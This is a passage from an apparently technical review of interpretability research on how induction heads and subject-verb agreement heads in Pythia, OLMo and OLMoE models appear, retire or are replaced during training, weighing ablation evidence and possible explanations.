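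At 20 billion tokens, removing OLMoE's departing heads lowered its accuracy by 10.3 points, so the model must have been right at least 10.3 percent of the time. Removing the late arrivals at the same point lowered it by 1.7 points, so at most a sixth of the model's accuracy depended on them. At the end of training, removing them eliminated 4.3 of the remaining 4.8 points, or about 90 percent. This is good evidence that the late arrivals became much more important, not just that their attention patterns changed.

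OLMoE's departing heads, as a group, also still accounted for 4.0 of the 4.8 points. The effects of the two groups add up to more than the model's total accuracy, so many correct predictions must depend on both.

Xu attributes the different results to what the heads became after they stopped doing induction. Those that became attention sinks no longer mattered, while those that became duplicate-token heads still did. The strongest support comes from comparing L6·H1 with L10·H2. Both are in the same model, so architecture and training data can't explain the difference.

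However, this compares only two heads, and L10·H2 was never a strong induction head. Its early selectivity was 59, just above the threshold, and it may have had little effect to begin with. Xu doesn't report the effect of removing it alone at that point, and reports no individual result for L7·H15, the other head that became a duplicate-token head. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, warn that removing one component can miss a role that several share, so a small effect doesn't prove that a head has no role.

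### How a duplicate-token head could help

L3·H15 separately supports the claim about duplicate-token heads. It was a duplicate-token head at every OLMoE checkpoint, and its induction selectivity never exceeded 1. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, while removing random heads lowered accuracy by 0.48 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.48. The z-score is therefore about (−3.2 + 0.48)/0.48, or −5.7, close to Xu's −5.6.

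Xu takes this as evidence that duplicate-token heads carry out the first step of induction, finding the earlier occurrence of the current token. If so, a head that changes from induction to duplicate detection has moved to another job within the same circuit.

The ablations support the claim that these heads matter, but not this explanation of what they do. The standard two-head account has no separate step for finding duplicates, because the induction head matches directly on the information written by the previous-token head.

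A duplicate-token head can't supply the answer by itself either. It attends from the second A to the first, and the model's vector for the first A contains no information about B, which comes later. The head could still pass on the information that A has occurred before, which might make later parts of the network more likely to copy. Three of OLMoE's four final induction heads are in later layers than L6·H1, so it could affect them. To test this, researchers could change L6·H1's output, let the change reach only one later head at a time, and check whether that head's attention to B falls.

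### What an attention test can miss

Xu concludes that the induction test includes heads that will later become sinks and leaves out heads that contribute to induction by attending elsewhere. Duplicate-token heads aren't the only example of the second problem. In the earlier study that introduced the test, Xu removed the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads from each finished model and measured accuracy on the same sequences:

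| Model | Accuracy before | After removing previous-token heads | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

In Pythia, none of these previous-token heads is among the three final induction heads, yet removing them eliminated induction. The effect was less specific to previous-token heads in OLMoE, where removing random heads also did considerable damage.

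A head's class can also depend on the text, because an induction head can look like a sink when there is no repetition to match. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) reports that three induction heads in GPT-2 put 79 to 97 percent of their attention on the first token when reading ordinary text. On repeated random sequences, their attention to the induction target reached 84 to 93 percent.

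*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes the same kind of behaviour in a one-layer model. At certain trigger tokens, the head attends to the preceding position and contributes to the prediction. Otherwise, it attends to the first token and contributes very little.

Xu's sequences do contain a repetition, so the lack of one can't explain why a head still looks like a sink there. But only one token repeats, so a head that has to match two tokens in a row could act as a sink on this test and still do induction on a longer repeated passage. The three retired Pythia heads may therefore have become more selective, copying only after a longer match. Scoring them on passages repeated in full would show whether this is the case or they have stopped doing induction.

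A sink label is also weak evidence that a head does nothing. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 14 models by setting supposedly inactive heads to zero while the models answered MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They chose the heads separately for each input and measured how many they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original.

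When they chose heads by attention to the first token, they could remove 4.6 percent of heads on average. With the best of their other criteria for each model, they could remove 12.2 percent. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the figures were 0.4 and 8.3 percent. The best criterion was usually the size of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer. Removing a head that outputs almost nothing can't change much, wherever it attends.

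Xu's evidence that some heads have retired comes from ablation, so these findings don't contradict it. They do show why the ablations were necessary. Researchers with only the attention scores would have missed L6·H1's contribution, and could also mistake a useful head that looks like a sink for an idle one.

### When attention sinks spread

Sinks become common mainly after the induction heads have formed. In Pythia 1B, they make up 11 percent of all heads at 6.3 billion tokens, 46 percent at 80 billion and 58 percent at the end. In OLMo, Xu found none up to 52 billion tokens, long after the first induction head had formed. By the end, sinks account for 81 percent of OLMo's heads and 76 percent of OLMoE's.

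Xu describes a sharp jump in OLMo, from 7 percent at 117 billion tokens to 70 percent at 264 billion. But those two checkpoints are about 70,000 steps apart, so the change could have been gradual.

Li found a similar order of events in Pythia 410M with a different measure. Sinks tend to damp differences between tokens, and Li measured how strongly the model's heads do this compared with randomly rearranged attention patterns. Li found no damping up to 1.1 billion training tokens. Damping reached 14 percent of its final strength by 2.1 billion and passed half by 8.4 billion, after the induction heads had formed. In 94.8 percent of the heads that became damping sinks, the attention pattern appeared before or together with the damping.

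In Xu's data, every head that became a sink was still one at the end of training, at every threshold Xu tried. Xu found no sinks in the first two layers of any model at any checkpoint.

About two thirds of Pythia's heads outside the first two layers end as sinks, so three of those heads picked at random would all be sinks more than a quarter of the time. The three heads that stopped doing induction in Pythia became sinks, but that therefore doesn't show that induction heads are especially likely to become sinks. OLMoE's two new duplicate-token heads are more surprising, given how common sinks are in that model.

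### One training run per model

The study is a preprint by a single author, and each of the three models comes from one training run. Xu expects other runs to show turnover too, but with different heads. The six runs of Xu's 51-million-parameter model support the expectation that the heads will differ, because the important heads were in the first layer in one run and in the last few layers in the others.

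Several of the conclusions rest on even fewer examples. Heads left the induction set in only two of the models, and induction heads became duplicate-token heads only in OLMoE. One model isn't enough to tell whether the cause was its mixture-of-experts design, its training data, its size or chance.

Induction heads don't always change during training. Xu followed a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters as its training data switched from one collection to another. The same five heads passed the induction threshold before the switch and 8,000 steps after it, an overlap of 1.00. But both collections were English web text, and the second stage was short compared with the hundreds of billions of tokens over which Pythia's and OLMoE's heads changed.

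Xu removed the groups at only two checkpoints per model, so the results don't show whether the departing heads stopped mattering as their attention changed or some time later. More frequent ablations would help show how heads lose their influence, and they would be feasible for Pythia 1B. Ji and colleagues have already followed all 144 of that model's heads and MLP blocks through all 154 public checkpoints on a bracket-matching task. They compared changes in each component's effect on predictions with changes in how sensitive those predictions were to its weights.

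Another limitation is that Xu tested the heads' retirement only with a synthetic test, not on ordinary text. In the finished OLMoE, Xu found that the four final induction heads also mattered on ordinary web text. At positions where the next token had already appeared, removing them reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did. Xu didn't repeat this check at earlier checkpoints or for the retired heads.

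### Accuracy on the test seems to fall

Xu concludes that the model's ability to do induction is stable while the heads behind it change. Xu's own ablations cast doubt on whether the ability is stable. Removing three heads from Pythia at 6.3 billion tokens lowered its accuracy by 10.2 points, so its accuracy before the removal must have been at least 10.2 percent. By the end of training it had fallen to 4.05 percent, a drop of at least 60 percent. By the same reasoning, OLMoE's accuracy fell by at least half, from 10.3 percent or more to 4.8 percent.

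Xu drew the random tokens from a range of 9,900, so a guess within that range would be right about 0.01 percent of the time. Even 4 percent is about 400 times better, so the result doesn't mean that the ability disappeared. But saying that "the model went on doing the same job" overstates the results on this test.

Longer training might be part of the reason. The 124-million-parameter model reached 16.1 percent accuracy on the same test after training on a 10-billion-token collection. Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters reached 4.7 and 3.7 percent after 300 billion tokens. These models also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

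*Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports a related decline in MultiBERTs, a set of models that fill in missing words. Their ability to use context alone to handle tokens they had never seen in training appeared early and later fell to chance. The parallel with Xu's test is imperfect because Pythia and OLMoE had seen the test tokens during training, though not in these random combinations. Still, the parallel suggests that a model can get worse at unfamiliar sequences while it gets better at ordinary language.

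Another possibility is that the finished models can still find the right token, but other components outweigh it. In one of Xu's control experiments, removing 11 randomly selected heads from Pythia's induction layers raised its accuracy from 4.05 to 36.05 percent. Eight further random selections gave an average of 8.0 percent, ranging from 0.65 to 28.3. Xu couldn't find a consistent cause, but the model could hardly have reached 36 percent if it had lost the information needed to copy.

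Top-prediction accuracy can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't show how close the right token came to ranking first. The stable in-context learning score that Olsson and colleagues found can't distinguish them either, because it isn't specific to induction. A better test of persistence would track the right token's logit and rank at every checkpoint, on both random sequences and repeated phrases in ordinary text. If the logit held steady while accuracy fell, the new heads would still be performing induction, and the decline would come from competing predictions.

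## Why the behaviour survives when its heads change

Pythia 1B and OLMoE could still do some induction at the end of training, even though more than half of their first induction heads had dropped out. There are at least four possible explanations, and more than one could apply to the same model. They predict different results when researchers score or remove heads before and after the change:

| Explanation | Before the change | After the change |
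|---|---|---|
| Spare heads already do the same job | Removing the first head alone does little damage | The spares carry on at about the same strength |
| Other heads learn the job during further training | The later heads contribute little | The later heads contribute much more |
| The head moves to another role in the same circuit | Removing the head does damage | Removing it still does damage, although it fails the induction test |
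| Noise moves a head across the threshold | The head scores close to the threshold | It still scores close to the threshold, and a repeat test may reverse the change |

### Spare heads in a small model

The clearest evidence for spare heads comes from very small models. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Each sequence shows two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeats one of the characters, and the model has to give its label. They assigned the labels at random in every sequence, so the model can't memorise them and has to look back.

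At first, the model divides its probability between the two labels in the sequence, so it is right about half the time. Then the loss drops suddenly and accuracy reaches 99.99 percent. Singh and colleagues scored each second-layer head by its attention to the right label minus its attention to the wrong one. All eight heads developed some induction behaviour. Head 3 formed first and became the strongest.

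| Second-layer heads left in the trained model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
| All except Head 3 | About 98% |
| Head 3 alone | About 98% |
| All except one of the others | Almost unchanged |

Removing any one induction head would have little effect, even though removing all of them would leave the model unable to do the task. Singh and colleagues therefore warn against relying only on removing heads one at a time, which can make a working head look useless.

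To find out why the model forms several induction heads, researchers trained it again with only one of its eight second-layer heads active throughout, and repeated this for each head. Each head learned the task alone, but more slowly than all eight together. The extra heads seem to speed up learning even though the finished model hardly needs them.

Head 3 also learned fastest on its own, which may explain why it became the strongest. But Head 1, the second to form in the full network, was the third slowest on its own, so how quickly a head learns depends partly on which other heads are learning at the same time.

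The induction heads also shared their previous-token heads. To trace the connections, the researchers kept one head in each layer and removed the rest. One of the three previous-token heads could supply three different induction heads, and induction Head 3 could use any of the three previous-token heads. The best pair reached 90 percent accuracy. A model wired this way could replace an induction head without building a new previous-token head for it.

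### What a replacement head would have to learn

Singh and colleagues also held some parts of the circuit at their ideal output throughout training, which they call clamping, to see how the remaining parts learned. They did this in the version of the model with Head 3 as its only second-layer head.

| Parts held at their ideal output | Parts left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
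| Previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

They conclude that the sudden drop comes from three interdependent sub-circuits, which handle the previous-token step, matching and copying. The model learns each one fairly smoothly once the other two are in place. The three also respond to different features of the data. Adding more characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, and adding more labels had the opposite effect.

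A replacement head in a trained language model would have working previous-token heads from the start, much like the model in the second row. It might therefore form faster than the first induction heads did, but the experiment didn't test this.

So far, these results on clamping, single-head training and shared wiring come only from two-layer models trained on one artificial task. Singh and colleagues studied how induction heads form, not how they stop performing induction. Their task also gives heads little else to learn, so keeping spare copies has almost no downside. In a language model, a redundant head could lower the loss by doing something else.

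Even the circuit differs somewhat from the standard two-head account, because the five first-layer heads that are not previous-token heads help with copying. Removing them while keeping the second layer's attention fixed reduced accuracy to 34 percent.

### Whether the large models had spare heads

Xu's ablations suggest that spare heads explain little of the turnover. When Xu removed the final induction heads from Pythia 1B, the model kept almost none of its accuracy. The retired heads should have preserved some of it if they had still been working as spares.

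The finished OLMoE model needed both the departing heads and the late arrivals, even though any spare heads in one group should have covered for the loss of the other.

The heads that took on the role late in OLMoE also contributed little at the first checkpoint, and OLMo's L12·H8 showed no preference for the induction target then, so none of them looks like a fully formed backup.

These tests could still miss weaker spares, because a head can raise the right token's rank without making it the top prediction.

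### Compensation during further training

Other heads can also learn the job later. A toy example shows how this could happen without much change in performance. Suppose two heads add $h_1$ and $h_2$ to the score of the right token, and the model needs a total of 1:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-h_1-h_2)^2$$

A split of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the same loss as 0.3 and 0.7. If training on something else reduces $h_1$ from 0.8 to 0.7, the total falls to 0.9, and gradient descent raises both heads at the same rate until each has gained 0.05. The split is then 0.75 and 0.25, so the second head has made up half of the first head's drop. If this happens repeatedly, the second head takes over while the total stays close to 1.

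Chen and colleagues found possible signs of compensation when they retrained small Pythia models after changing the training passages that most influence induction heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened as others strengthened. The 14-million-parameter model showed no such pattern. The passages that most influenced one of its induction heads also tended to influence the others, and changing those passages strengthened or weakened the heads together.

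The difference may be because the larger model has more heads that could take on the job. But the experiment changed the training text, which affects every head directly. A head that got stronger may have been responding to the new mix of text, not to the weakness of another head. The changes also happened while the heads were first forming, much earlier than the turnover in Pythia 1B.

A cleaner test would keep the text the same, switch off one established induction head and continue training. If other heads then strengthened more than in an unaltered run, compensation would be the likely cause. Clamping makes this test possible, and Singh and colleagues estimate that each iteration takes about three times as much computation as the same analysis on a saved checkpoint.

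### The agreement heads in Pythia

The best-documented case of some heads taking over a job from others in a public training run involves grammar rather than induction. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". They followed Pythia 1B and ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model.

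They measured the agreement gap $G$, the average log of how many times more probable the right verb is than the wrong one. For each head, they then calculated two shares:

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{G-G_{\text{avg}}}{G}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{G-G_{\text{swap}}}{G-G_{\text{twin}}}$$

For $G_{\text{avg}}$, they replaced the head's output with its average. For $G_{\text{swap}}$, they replaced it with the head's output on a twin sentence, in which "key" becomes "keys". $G_{\text{twin}}$ is the gap when the model runs on the twin sentence, and it is still measured in favour of the original verb.

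In the finished Pythia 1B, for example, the gap is 3.48. Averaging the output of head L13·H7 reduces it to 1.15, so the head's necessity is 2.33/3.48, or 67 percent. Swapping the output turns the gap to −1.25, and the twin sentence gives −3.48, so its sufficiency is 4.73/6.96, or 68 percent. The researchers ranked heads by the lower of the two figures:

| Step | Tokens | L15·H7 | L15·H2 | L13·H7 |
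|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 42.5% | 48.4% | Below 1.7% |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 49.4% | 30.7% | Below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 10 billion | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 17 billion | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 38 billion | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 105 billion | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The model kept its agreement ability while its main agreement head changed. Accuracy was already 99.0 percent at step 2,000 and ended slightly lower, at 94.8 percent, while the agreement gap grew from 3.21 to 3.48.

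L13·H7 contributed almost nothing at first, so it did not start out as a backup. From step 5,000 onwards, the three scores total 77 to 87 percent at every checkpoint, although the split between them changes completely. This resembles the toy example, but the scores are not strictly additive, so the near-constant total is only suggestive.

The order of events doesn't clearly show that L13·H7 made up for a loss. It started to rise before L15·H7 started to fall, which suggests that a more useful head displaced an older one. But L15·H2 had been declining since step 1,000, so L13·H7 could also have been compensating for that decline.

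The parts of the network that supply the number information changed less than the head that carries it. Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest group of MLP neurons at the subject word that accounted for at least half of the effect. The group shrank from about 555 neurons at step 2,000 to about 31 at the end. It had 21 neurons at step 18,000, and 18 of those were also in the final group. Many of the important neurons gradually switched from supplying L15·H7 to supplying L13·H7. The new head could use inputs that already existed, as with the shared previous-token heads in the two-layer models.

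L13·H7 is also two layers earlier than the heads it replaced, which might make it more useful because neurons in the last two layers can work on its output. But the leading head doesn't always move earlier. In the smaller model, it moved to an earlier layer in three runs, to a later one in two and within the same layer in one. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, spread-out circuit serves as a scaffold for a sparser one, but they didn't test this or any other cause.

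### Induction heads in models that copy their layers

At first sight, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* suggests much more continuity. The researchers grew a four-layer model to 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters by repeatedly copying four layers from the middle of the network. Each copy started with the original's weights and then trained independently. Training covered 100 billion tokens in total.

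The researchers took the 12 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores at the end and traced each back to the original four layers:

- All 12 descend from just four heads.
- Ten descend from two heads, L2·H9 and L2·H10, which already had high scores before the first layers were added.
- The other two descend from heads that started with low scores and developed induction later.

These family lines help explain why the model's average induction score recovered after the early additions disrupted it. Most of the strongest heads at the end inherited their induction behaviour from early heads, so the model didn't have to learn it from scratch each time.

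The two studies don't conflict, because they define continuity differently. Yao and colleagues ask whether the same head, in the same position, still has the largest effect. The depth-growth study counts a copy in another layer as a continuation of the original. Judged by position, the heads in the depth-growth study changed a great deal. L2·H9 is still among the final 12, but L2·H10 is not, although three of its copies are. If those two heads are the early set, its Jaccard overlap with the final 12 is 1/13, or about 0.08.

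The depth-growth study also traced heads only backwards, so it shows where the final heads came from but not how many early induction heads or their copies lost the behaviour. The same backward search in Pythia 1B would have missed the three early heads that dropped out.

The depth-growth study also chose heads differently, by their attention on repeated random text, while Yao and colleagues chose them by their effect on predictions. The ordinary 3-billion-parameter model in the depth-growth study has no copied layers, so following all its early induction heads forward would give a fairer comparison with Pythia.

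Copying layers to grow a model may also create spare induction heads, since each copied head starts with the same weights as the original. Removing a large share of induction heads did more damage in the grown model than in the ordinary one. The remaining copies may compensate for the loss of others until too few are left, but the study didn't test whether one copy can replace another.

### Changes of role and changes in measurement

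A change of role can explain part of the turnover in OLMoE, where L6·H1 still mattered as a duplicate-token head. It can't explain the losses in Pythia, because the three retired heads there no longer had a measurable effect.

Noise is a plausible explanation when a head ends close to the threshold, as Pythia's L5·H7 did. Noise also makes some rankings look less stable than they are. In all ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the set of the three most important agreement heads changed between step 2,000 and the end, but the gap between third and fourth place may be too small to matter. In the finished Pythia 1B, the third-ranked head scored 6.4 percent and the fourth 3.9 percent, so a small change could reverse their order.

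The ablation results are also noisy. Xu repeated a random-removal control with eight more selections of heads in each of the three larger models. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.40 percentage points in OLMo but 3.49 in OLMoE. Because OLMoE's departing heads and late arrivals each had an effect of about 4 points at the end of training, comparing them with a single random selection would be unreliable. Xu's turnover study used four to eight selections, and this control removed larger groups of heads, whose effects may vary more.

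Noise can't explain the largest changes, such as the near-total loss of induction in OLMoE's L7·H15 or the steady rise of Pythia's L13·H7.

### How much depends on the random seed

Repeated training runs can show whether the same kind of head does the job each time. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. A standard transformer's design treats Head 3 and Head 5 identically, so two runs could have equivalent circuits with different head numbers. A head's layer is more informative because it determines which other parts of the model can use the head's output.

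Trott tracked attention to the previous token in nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. This attention emerged at around step 1,000 in all four sizes. Its curves over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. This is a lenient test, since any two curves that rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. The location of the heads varied more than the timing. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only attention and did not test how the heads affected predictions.

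The number of induction heads can also vary between runs. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compares four runs of the same two-layer model. Two runs produced two induction heads each, and the other two produced one each.

Yao and colleagues' results are more useful for studying turnover, because they cover both an early checkpoint and the end of training in ten runs of Pythia 410M:

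| Run | Leading agreement head at step 2,000 | Leading head at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | L22·H11 | Same |
| 1 | L19·H15 | Same |
| 2 | L23·H10 | L21·H9 |
| 3 (loss spike) | L23·H11 | L23·H0 |
| 4 (loss spike) | L17·H8 | L22·H6 |
| 5 | L20·H15 | Same |
| 6 | L21·H6 | L22·H4 |
| 7 | L17·H3 | Same |
| 8 | L22·H7 | L16·H13 |
| 9 | L23·H1 | L16·H14 |

No two runs have the same leading head at either point. All the leading heads are in the last third of the network, so the leading head's approximate depth is more consistent than its exact position. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs, or in four of the eight without loss spikes.

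The spikes seem to have caused a more drastic change. In run 3, none of the 12 most important subject neurons at step 50,000 was in the final group of about 30, although the model kept its ability to do agreement. In run 4, the model lost much of the ability and had to relearn it, and only one of 35 neurons remained. A sudden disturbance can therefore force a model to rebuild a circuit, but the other four changes of leader happened without such a disturbance.

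These Pythia runs differ in both starting weights and the order of training data, so they can't show which determines the leading head. The two-layer experiments suggest that the starting weights matter. Singh and colleagues took finished first layers from three networks with different seeds and trained a new second layer on top of each. The second layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same seed, even though all three first layers contained working previous-token heads.

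The variation between runs of Pythia 410M also affects how to read Xu's study, which has only one run per model. A researcher who had only one of the ten runs would have had a 40 percent chance of seeing no change of leader for agreement. Other runs of Pythia 1B might likewise keep more of their first induction heads, or lose them all. Researchers could use the extra Pythia runs to test this in models of up to 410 million parameters, but none of the studies described here follows individual induction heads through those runs.
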